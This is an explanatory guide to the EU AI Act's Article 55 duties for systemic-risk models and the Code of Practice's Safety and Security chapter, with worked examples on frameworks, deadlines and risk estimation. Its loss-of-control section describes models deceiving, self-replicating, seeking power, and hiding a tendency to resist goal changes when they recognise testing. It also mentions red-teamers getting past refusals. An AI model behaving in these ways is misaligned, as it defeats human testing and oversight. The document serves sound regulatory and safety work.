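# Risk assessment, incident reporting and security duties for systemic-risk models under the EU AI Act

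## What Article 55 requires and how the Code of Practice answers it

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of them cover AI systems, the finished products and services that people use. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Article 55, in that chapter, places extra duties on the companies behind the most capable of these models: they must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the large-scale risks that may come from it, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

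The four duties take up about 120 words of law, which don't specify how much testing is enough, what level of risk a company may accept or how many days it has to file a report. Most of the working detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, divides it into three chapters, and only the Safety and Security chapter (the Code, for short) deals with Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the four duties into ten commitments. A signatory is a company that signs the Code and relies on it to show compliance.

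The duties in Article 55 depend on the meaning of "systemic risk". Under the definition in Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. On this wording, the definition excludes harms that any older, weaker model could equally cause. What counts as a systemic risk also changes as the technology advances, since the European Commission explains systemic risks as risks of large-scale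 harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of most of the other basic terms. A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or free. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the Act's references to it legally mean the Commission. "Systemic-risk model" is short for a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the only kind that Article 55 covers.

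### The four duties

Article 55(1)(a) requires a provider to evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. For a new language model, this could mean hiring chemists to spend weeks trying to get past the model's refusals and extract help with a nerve agent. The provider must also document the testing, including what the chemists tried.

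Point (b) is the broadest duty. It requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may stem from the model's development, release or use. This means considering what harm could result from the capabilities that evaluations find. Suppose tests show that a model finds software vulnerabilities far faster than human specialists. The provider then has to work out how attackers could use it against a target such as a power grid operator, how likely and how severe such an attack would be, and what would reduce the danger. It might, for example, limit the full capability to security firms it has vetted.

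Point (c) requires the provider to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report the relevant information, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 3(49) limits serious incidents to those that lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law's only deadline is "without undue delay", but the Code is much more exact. For example, if a model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of a water supply, a signatory would have to send its initial report within two days of learning of that involvement.

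Point (d) requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A thief would most want the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider's safeguards. The duty also covers buildings and machines, so a provider that encrypted its weights but let any contractor into the server hall would meet only part of it.

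These duties add to those for providers of ordinary general-purpose models, which include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Act's first revision left them unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them.

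### Which companies the duties bind

A model falls under Article 55 if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary computer calculations) in total. That is a hundred times the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII. A provider that objects can ask for reassessment after six months at the earliest.

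Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will meet it. The second trigger matters because a company usually plans how much computing power it will use before a training run, and often knows well before the run ends that the model will meet the threshold. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission has explained that if it accepts the argument, the extra duties cease to apply when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so contesting the classification does not delay them.

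The Act applies to providers outside the EU if they place models on the EU market. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models are excused from some paperwork if they release them as open source, but *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, confirms that this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually avoids these duties, because the Commission's guidelines treat it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

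### Three ways to show compliance

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to demonstrate compliance. A provider may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. It may comply with a harmonised standard, a European standard adopted by standards bodies at the Commission's request. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

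Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. Under Article 55, only compliance with harmonised standards does, and only to the extent that the standards cover the duty in question. The article uses weaker language for codes of practice, saying that providers "may rely on" them. The Code itself states, among its objectives, that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

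A provider that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply on the points the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. A signatory to the Code has good evidence of compliance and a recognised way of presenting it, but the European Commission can still find that it has breached Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Since the Omnibus, Article 56(6) has required the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, but that assessment can't establish that a particular company has applied the code properly.

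The Commission promises companies that sign the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance with the copyright and transparency duties by other means. A company that signs nothing must still meet Article 55's four duties. It isn't bound by the Code's deadlines and formats, but it must persuade the Commission that its alternative measures are adequate.

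### From four duties to ten commitments

The Code cites Article 55(1) as a whole under every commitment, without assigning the commitment to point (a), (b), (c) or (d). The last two columns of the table are therefore based on the content of each commitment.

| No. | Commitment | What the signatory undertakes | Main duty | Also serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Adopt, apply and update a standing document on how it manages systemic risk across its models (the Framework) | (b) | (a), (c), (d) |
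| 2 | Systemic risk identification | List the systemic risks that stem from the model and develop scenarios for each | (b) | – |
| 3 | Systemic risk analysis | Gather information, evaluate the model, model and estimate each risk, monitor the model after release | (a), (b) | (c) |
| 4 | Systemic risk acceptance determination | Set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only if the model meets them | (b) | – |
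| 5 | Safety mitigations | Put in place safeguards that withstand attack, such as filters or staged access | (b) | – |
| 6 | Security mitigations | Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft, leaks and unauthorised access | (d) | (b) |
| 7 | Safety and Security Model Reports | Justify the release of a model in a report to the AI Office and keep it current (the Model Report) | (b) | (a), (d) |
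| 8 | Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Give named levels of the company responsibility for systemic risk, and the resources to handle it | (b) | (c) |
| 9 | Serious incident reporting | Track, document and report serious incidents | (c) | (b) |
| 10 | Additional documentation and transparency | Keep records for the AI Office and publish summaries where systemic risk requires it | (b) | (a) |

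Eight of the Code's ten commitments correspond mainly to point (b), one of them jointly with point (a), while incident reporting and security get one commitment each. Model evaluation comes first in Article 55 but has no commitment of its own, and is instead one step of the risk analysis in Commitment 3. This reflects how the drafters understood model evaluation, which the Code's glossary describes as a technique for assessing systemic risk that can be used at every stage. A signatory therefore tests a model to judge a particular risk, and high scores unconnected to any risk scenario would do little to help it comply.

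Under Commitments 2 to 6, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete the full process at least once before placing the model on the market. Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, loss of human control over a model, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

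Article 55 never mentions committees, but the Code's rule about who sits on a risk committee rests on the verb "mitigate" in point (b). Samwald and colleagues count three kinds of mitigation: safety measures (Commitment 5), security measures (Commitment 6) and "governance mitigations" (Commitments 1 and 7 to 10). This reading of "mitigate" is broad but defensible, since a safeguard that nobody in the company is responsible for tends not to last. Signatories have accepted it. A provider on the alternative route could propose a different internal organisation and leave the Commission to judge whether it is adequate.

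### Rules for reading the commitments

Many of the commitments use open words such as "appropriate", so their interpretation depends a good deal on the ten recitals at the front of the Code. The recital on lifecycle management extends the work across the model's whole life, including development before and after release. A provider that assessed its model thoroughly at release and never again would breach the Code even if nothing went wrong. It is less clear how far the Act itself applies before release, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before then.

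Under the same recital, signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept among themselves as the best available method. If every large developer tested for biological risk with the same exam questions, but researchers had shown that trials with human novices reveal dangers the questions miss, following industry custom would not normally be enough. The questions could still suffice if the model failed even the simplest ones and this conclusively ruled out the risk. The standard also rises as research advances, so a method that satisfied the Code in 2025 can fall short later even if the text does not change.

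Under the principle of proportionality, however, the depth of scrutiny, particularly the detail of documents and reports, should match the systemic risk at that point in the model's life. A signatory need not repeat an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. A separate recital on the precautionary principle limits how far a company can use proportionality to justify doing less. Where scientific data are missing or too poor for a complete assessment, signatories are to take into account where capabilities and adoption are heading, so a lack of evidence does little to justify a less thorough assessment.

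Signatories also agree to consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, because these can change what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They must read every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and this aim settles any remaining doubt about what a provision means. A literal reading that left a foreseeable danger unexamined would be hard to defend. The recital on innovation leaves room for a signatory to use a more efficient method than the usual one if it can demonstrate equal or better safety.

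Smaller firms get some relief. The Code provides for simplified compliance, as far as proportionate, for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), companies that have outgrown the SME category but face similar administrative burdens. The Omnibus has since written definitions of both into the Act, by reference to two Commission recommendations. In the commitments themselves the relief is modest:

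- An SME or SMC may give less detail in its Model Report, to the extent that its size and capacity make this necessary.
- It may put one member of its supervisory body in charge of overseeing systemic risk, where a larger company would use a committee.
- It may ask the AI Office for help with post-market monitoring, which includes giving outside evaluators access to the model.

Under the recitals, small firms may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but none of the ten commitments exempts them from testing their models, deciding whether the risk is acceptable or securing the weights. This makes sense because a model that could help with a biological attack is no safer when a small company built it.

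### When the duties apply

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, under Article 113(b). For the first year, the AI Office's policy was to treat signatories that did not implement every commitment at once as acting in good faith, and to work with them towards full compliance. That period has ended, and the European Commission says that from 2 August 2026 it enforces all obligations of general-purpose model providers and can impose fines. The leniency did not suspend the law, so a systemic-risk model released in the autumn of 2025 came under Article 55 from the day of its release.

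Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply under Article 111(3), according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The extension applies only to the older models, so a provider with one model from early 2025 and another from 2026 has to satisfy Article 55 for the newer one now. The Commission set out the 2027 date before the Omnibus amended Article 111, so a provider should check the consolidated article before relying on the extension.

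## Writing, confirming and updating the safety framework

A signatory's first task under the Code is to write its Framework, the standing document on how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models. The Framework must be state of the art and take into account models the company is still developing or only uses internally, as well as those on the market. Commitment 1 requires the company to apply the Framework, give the AI Office access to each version, and check at least once a year that it is still adequate and that staff follow it.

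### What the Framework must contain

Measure 1.1 requires a high-level description of the processes and measures, existing and planned, through which the signatory will follow the Code. Every Framework must also set out:

- the trigger points at which the company will run lighter tests during a model's life, with reasons for choosing them;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including the systemic risk tiers (measurable levels, defined at least by what a model can do), with a justification;
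- in outline, the safety and security measures the company would need at each tier;
- for each risk that has tiers, a forecast of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to develop, release or use a model, and by what process;
- who in the company is responsible for which part of the work;
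- how the company will update the Framework, and how it will determine that an update has the approvals it needs.

Some of these items can be short. For instance, a company may answer that no outsider influences its decisions, but it has to write that down.

How much the high-level description has to cover is debatable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, interprets the requirement as covering Commitments 2 to 6, which deal with risk assessment and with safety and security measures. But the Code also counts governance as mitigation, so on the plain wording the description should extend to Model Reports and incident handling. The template has sections on both, so a company that follows its structure would meet the requirement on either reading.

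The template is a good guide to what an entry should look like, but copying its content would be a mistake, because METR states that it does not believe the document is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. In the August 2025 version, one tier for cyber offence covers models that succeed half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company would have to verify the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber capabilities. The security measures come first because someone could steal the model even if the company never releases it.

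The acceptance criteria have already caused some friction over "marginal-risk" clauses, which frameworks can include to cover cases where a company might go ahead because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The Signatory Taskforce, a forum of signatories that the AI Office chairs, discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Code contains no exception for competitive pressure. A signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so one that relied on a marginal-risk clause would have to explain why a competitor's release makes its own model's risk acceptable.

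### Forecasting the next tier

The forecasts matter because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company puts the chance of having a model beyond its current cyber tier at 10% within four months, 50% within nine and 90% within twenty. The security upgrade it has promised for the next tier takes six months to install. Even if work starts today, the chance that the model is ready before the upgrade is between 10% and 50%. The company therefore needs a faster upgrade or a plan to hold the model back. A forecast with a single date, such as "early next year", would not have shown this risk.

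Under the Code, signatories may give their forecasts as time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys or on estimates produced jointly with other providers. They must justify each estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and for the justification, assumptions and uncertainties. Signatories must also use best efforts to collect information for the forecasts from models already on the market. If customers are getting a released model to do far more than expected from its tests, the signatory should probably move the forecast date for the next tier earlier.

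The Taskforce had discussed forecasting at its previous meeting. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes the estimates as a proposed requirement, but Measure 1.1 has contained this requirement since the Code's publication. The report also mentions a newer idea, that the Commission may use aggregate forecasts from across the industry. The AI Office could then compare one company's unusually distant date with those forecasts.

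### Trigger points and light tests

Under the Commission's guidelines, in passages that METR quotes, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training on bulk data, and so does the continuous assessment of risk. Anything the provider later develops from the same run counts as the same model. A company therefore can't treat a fine-tuned version as a new model or leave all its testing to the weeks before release.

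The full set of evaluations is too slow and expensive to run every week, so the Code provides for lighter tests, such as automated question sets, at trigger points the company chooses. These tests don't have to meet the quality standards for full evaluations. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available when the model runs, or "affordances", which include the tools and systems a model can reach.

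Companies were scheduling tests before the Code existed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features that their policies share. The final Code is less specific about trigger points than its third draft was. ALLAI, which took part in the drafting consultations, objects in its assessment, *GPAI Code of Practice*, that the Code leaves assessment milestones largely to the providers, which is a fair description. The main check on a provider's choice is its duty to justify the trigger points in the Framework, but the METR template has only a bracketed reminder to add the reasons.

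A good trigger point comes before the decision it is meant to inform, and an outsider could verify it. "We will test when capabilities have changed materially" fails because the company would normally learn of the change from the test. Compute is easier to verify, but the interval between tests has to be short enough. If training takes a model from 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 operations, testing at every doubling produces three tests, while testing at every tenfold increase produces none. Testing every six months could miss a four-month training run.

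Compute alone isn't enough either, because a model can gain abilities from later training or new tools with little extra compute. METR's template therefore adds tests after each post-training phase, before new teams get access, before the model receives new tools, and before the company uses it to run significant internal operations. The last of these tests partly addresses another of ALLAI's concerns, that highly capable models can cause harm through leaks or insider misuse while still inside the company.

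The Framework should also specify what the company will do after a bad result. Measure 1.2 requires the company to widen or deepen its assessment, or to start a full one, on the basis of the light tests, monitoring after release and information about serious incidents. It doesn't specify which score should lead to which response. If the company's Framework doesn't either, the company will collect scores that nobody has to act on.

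### When the full assessment has to be repeated

If a signatory completed the full four-step assessment (identification, analysis, acceptance decision and, where needed, safeguards) before release, it must repeat the assessment whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Such grounds can arise from new capabilities, new uses, a serious incident or near miss, or better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. The signatory must also repeat the assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. This six-month requirement does not apply if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

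The time allowed depends on whether the company caused the change. If a company wants to let a released model run code on customers' machines, and this would undermine its earlier reasoning about cyber attacks, it must finish the full assessment before it switches the feature on. If outside researchers discover a prompting technique that makes the existing model much better at hacking, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after it finds out to finish the assessment. In either case, it doesn't have to repeat its work on nerve agents if the change has no bearing on chemistry.

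### A calendar for a June release

A signatory must confirm its Framework by the earlier of two deadlines: four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, or two weeks before placing the model on the market. A Framework is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. For example, a company that notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027 and plans to release the model on 28 June must confirm its Framework by 31 May, because the other deadline falls on 14 June.

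| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2027 | The company notifies the Commission |
| 31 May | Last day to confirm the Framework, four weeks after notification |
| 7 June | Last day to give the AI Office the unredacted text, if the company confirmed it on 31 May |
| 14 June | Two weeks before release: has no effect here, because the 31 May limit is earlier |
| 28 June | Release, after a full assessment |
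| 28 December | Next full assessment and updated Model Report, if the first report went in on release day and no exception applies |
| 28 June 2028 | Latest date for the first Framework assessment |

If the company postpones the release to September, the Framework is still due on 31 May. If it brings the release forward to 7 June, the deadline moves to 24 May, because the date two weeks before release now comes first. The notification date sets the deadline whenever the release is more than six weeks later.

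For large models it will usually be much further away than that. The duty to notify can arise while the company is still planning the training run, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, which draws on the Commission's guidelines. The company has two weeks to notify and four more to confirm the Framework, so at most six weeks from the day it knows. The Framework may therefore be due months before there is a finished model to test, and the company has to write it from forecasts and experience with earlier models.

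The Code sets no separate deadline for a company that already has a Framework when it starts on its next model. The natural reading is that the existing Framework counts if the company has updated it to account for the new model.

The company must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it, and the same applies to every later update. Model Reports may leave out what national security law requires the company to withhold, but the measure on Frameworks contains no such exception. In the example, the AI Office would have the document for three weeks before release. It can ask questions during that time, but Commitment 1 does not make the release depend on its approval.

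### The Framework assessment

The signatory must assess the Framework every 12 months, counted from the model's release. It must do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the Framework's adequacy or the signatory's adherence to it. The Code's examples are a planned change in model development that could make a risk unacceptable, serious incidents or near misses that point to an unacceptable risk, and a material change in the risks themselves, such as safeguards losing their effect. The incidents need not involve the signatory's own models. For example, a signatory may have to assess its Framework at once if attackers find a way to strip the refusals from a competitor's comparable model and the signatory relies on the same kind of refusals.

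The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company checks whether its processes suit the risks from its models, given how it develops, releases and uses them now and expects to over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists every departure from the Framework since the last assessment, the reasons for each, and any measures it needs to keep to the Framework in future. If it finds a risk of further departures, it must draw up a remediation plan.

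Suppose a company skipped two of its five trigger-point tests because its testing team was understaffed. The assessment has to record both omissions and the reason. If the shortage will last, the plan might be to hire testers or automate more of the work. The company could also remove two trigger points from the Framework, but then it would have to justify the remaining three and explain the change in a changelog, which the AI Office would see.

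The company doesn't have to automatically send the assessment to the AI Office, because it must provide access only to the Framework and its updates. But the AI Office can ask for the company's records of key risk management decisions. The yearly review in METR's template also draws on SB-53, California's frontier AI law, so a company subject to both regimes could probably run one process for both.

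If the assessment shows that the Framework needs changing, the company must update it without undue delay. The European Commission's *General FAQ* commits the AI Office to reviewing the Code at least every two years, but a Framework has to remain state of the art throughout, so the company can't simply wait for the Code to change. For emergencies, the Code's chairs recommended allowing updates to the Code with immediate effect in very rare cases, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

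Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. The changelog in METR's template has one good entry, which records that METR removed two examples of how to judge overall risk because they appeared not to comply with the Code. A poor entry reads only "Reorganized or moved some content", without naming the content. The changelog also dates the latest version to 26 November 2025, while the front page gives 18 November. This hardly matters in a template, but in a real Framework it could leave the AI Office unsure which version was in force when the company made a decision.

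### How a weak Framework shows itself

Some weaknesses are visible in the Framework's text, such as a tier without measures or a forecast without assumptions. If a company promises only "enhanced safeguards" for the next cyber tier, the AI Office can't judge whether the company is ready for that tier, or later whether it kept its promise. Suppose a company forecasts that its models will reach the next tier "not before 2029", and one reaches it in 2027. If the company never stated how much compute it expected to use or how fast it thought its methods would improve, nobody can tell whether it was careless or unlucky, and it can't use the error to improve its next forecast.

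Undocumented departures are harder to find because the text of the Framework can be excellent even when the company doesn't follow it, so the AI Office has to compare it with the Model Report and the company's records. If the company commits in the Framework to a test before each new tool goes live, and its records show that a tool went live on 3 March and was tested on 20 March, the next assessment should list the departure and give the reason. If the assessment doesn't list it, the company either didn't notice the departure or chose not to record it, and both are worse signs than the late test. Recording the departure doesn't excuse it, since signatories commit to implementing the Framework as well as writing it, but it gives the company a chance to correct the cause before the next tool goes live.

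## Identifying the risks and estimating their size

Commitment 2 requires every signatory to include the four specified systemic risks in its assessment, regardless of its model's capabilities. Each signatory must also search for other systemic risks in five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

### The four mandatory risks

In Appendix 1.4 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues define the four risks as follows:

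- CBRN: the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, acquire, release or use such weapons or materials, or significantly increasing the damage they could do.
- Loss of control: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and a model creating or improving AI on its own.
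- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, including on critical infrastructure. It might do so by automating the search for vulnerabilities or by writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the Code stresses long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

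A model that helps one teenager deface a school website doesn't create a cyber offence risk under this definition, because the attack is neither large nor sophisticated. The CBRN definition covers accidents, so a provider also has to consider well-meaning amateurs who follow a model's instructions while working with a dangerous pathogen.

Signatories identify possible sources of a risk using the non-exhaustive list in Appendix 1.3. The list has 14 capabilities (what a model can do), 10 propensities (what it tends to do) and 13 affordances and other factors, which include the tools the model can use, the number of its users and the motivation of possible attackers. Sources often matter in combination. For example, a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it is fairly harmless alone, but if the model also tends to resist changes to its goals, it may hide that tendency during tests.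 With access to the company's servers and little human oversight, it could then act on that tendency. The provider may not know how to remove the capability or the propensity, but it can restrict the server access.

### The open search

For the open search, the signatory first lists risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic. It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power, harm to non-human welfare and child sexual abuse material. It must also consider incidents, near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. It then decides which of these risks are systemic by applying the three parts of the legal definition, which the Code calls "essential characteristics": whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, whether it has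 a significant impact on the EU market, and whether it can spread at scale across the value chain.

Appendix 1.1 lists public mental health as one of its examples. Suppose a provider's model powers companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, and the provider suspects that some users become dependent on them and suffer worse mental health.

The first characteristic is the hardest to establish. People could also become attached to a chatbot that runs on a much older model, and if they suffer equally, the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. But if the provider finds that the harm depends on a new model's lifelike voice or skill at persuasion, it has to judge whether a weaker version of the same harm in older models counts against specificity. The Code's chairs would probably say that it does. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they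 call this specificity the core of the definition and ask the Commission to declare that it will apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. A looser reading has some support in the Code, which lists "the risk increases with model capabilities" as a contributing characteristic, but contributing characteristics only inform the judgement and can't replace an essential one.

Whether an impact is significant depends partly on how many people it affects. If 10 million people in the EU use companion chatbots and one in a thousand suffers serious harm, 10,000 people are affected. Neither the Act nor the Code gives a threshold, but it would be hard to call serious harm to 10,000 people insignificant. It is harder to tell how many of them would have become ill anyway, since lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot.

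Whether the impact can spread across the value chain depends on its cause. If the model itself tends to flatter users and discourage them from leaving, the tendency will probably appear in every companion app that other companies build on it. If the harm comes from one app's design, such as messages that make users feel guilty for logging off, it may be limited to that app. The provider could compare several apps that use the same model to identify the cause, but it may not have access to their data.

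A cautious provider would treat this risk as systemic if the evidence on the first characteristic were mixed, because the Code adopts a precautionary principle and requires signatories to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith. But providers have an incentive to drop a candidate risk at this stage, because they then avoid all further work on it. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking" if providers control how they measure risk. Their warning concerns the Act's risk classes for AI systems, but signatories to the Code have the same kind of discretion.

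### From a scenario to an estimate

A systemic risk scenario is a description of how a risk might materialise. For cyber offence, one could be that a criminal group uses the model to break into a power grid operator and cut off a region's electricity. Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for every identified risk, in an "appropriate" number and level of detail. This would be a real change for much of the industry if Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, are right that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. (Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups.)

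The signatory also gathers what the Code calls model-independent information, which isn't tied to one model. Measure 3.1 suggests methods such as web searches, literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and surveys of the public. In the power grid scenario, the signatory has to use outside sources to find out how many groups are capable of such an attack and what a blackout costs, because no test of the model can provide those figures. Its model evaluations help to show how much the model would improve an attacker's chances.

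Under Measure 3.3, the signatory connects this information through risk modelling, setting out each step on the pathway from the model to the harm. For example, an attacker might have to get into the operator's network, move through it undetected, and then disrupt the control systems. If the chances of success at each step are 20%, 25% and 20%, each assuming that the previous step worked, the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time. A model that doubles the chance of getting in, to 40%, doubles the overall success rate to 2%, even if it doesn't help with the other two steps. The signatory can also use the pathway to see which tests would be most informative and where a safeguard would reduce the risk most.

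Under Measure 3.4, the signatory then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may use a score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or numerical ranges and probability distributions. Both the modelling and the estimation methods must be at least state of the art.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 200 groups capable of the attack, 5% of them attempt it in any year, and each success causes €500 million of harm. That makes ten attempts a year. Without the model, 1% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is:

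200 × 5% × 1% × €500 million = €50 million a year

With the model, the success rate is 2% and the expected harm is €100 million a year, which is €50 million more than without it. The table shows how changing one input affects the result.

| Change to the inputs | Expected harm without the model (€ million a year) | Expected harm with the model (€ million a year) | Rise (€ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
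| None | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Only 0.5% of groups attempt an attack | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% of groups attempt an attack | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| The success rate with the model is 20%, not 2% | 50 | 1,000 | 950 |
| The model also raises the share of groups that attempt an attack from 5% to 8% | 50 | 160 | 110 |

If the assumed attempt rate could be ten times too high or too low, the estimated harm could be anywhere from €5 million to €500 million a year. A tenfold error in the number of groups or the harm per success has the same effect, because the formula multiplies all three. Errors also compound, so if the attempt rate and the harm per success are both ten times higher than assumed, the model adds €5 billion in harm a year.

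The estimate is even more sensitive to the success rate with the model. A tenfold error in that rate makes the rise nineteen times larger, because the 1% baseline does not change. This is also the input that depends most on the provider's own tests, so a test that misses some of the model's capabilities could badly distort the estimate. As the last row of the table shows, an attack that works more often may also attract more attackers, and a calculation that treats the two inputs as independent will miss this.

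An average also doesn't show that in most years no attack succeeds, while in a bad year the harm is €500 million or more. With ten independent attempts a year, the model raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 18%. The provider could truthfully report the model's effect as a 2% chance of success per attempt, an 18% chance of a successful attack per year, or an 87% chance per decade. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a probability is ambiguous until someone defines the event it refers to. Measure 3.4 doesn't specify the event or the period, so a careful provider would state both alongside the number.

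### Research on numerical estimates

The most detailed public attempt to do this for AI comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the same kinds of factors as in the example: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. They first use incident data and expert review to estimate the risk without AI. Then they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give ranges as well as best guesses. A computer draws thousands of values from those ranges and calculates the risk for each draw, which produces a distribution instead of a single figure.

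Choosing the scenarios is a large part of the work. The types of attacker, target and attack in the method's examples combine into 560 possible scenarios, which the researchers narrow down by plausibility, historical frequency and how AI could help. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. This is a weakness for systemic-risk models, because the assessment should also find new kinds of attack.

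*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine cyber scenarios. The best models of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of them, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. The estimated damage fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to estimates that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly to ranges narrower than those for the baseline, so the fall may be an artefact of the method.

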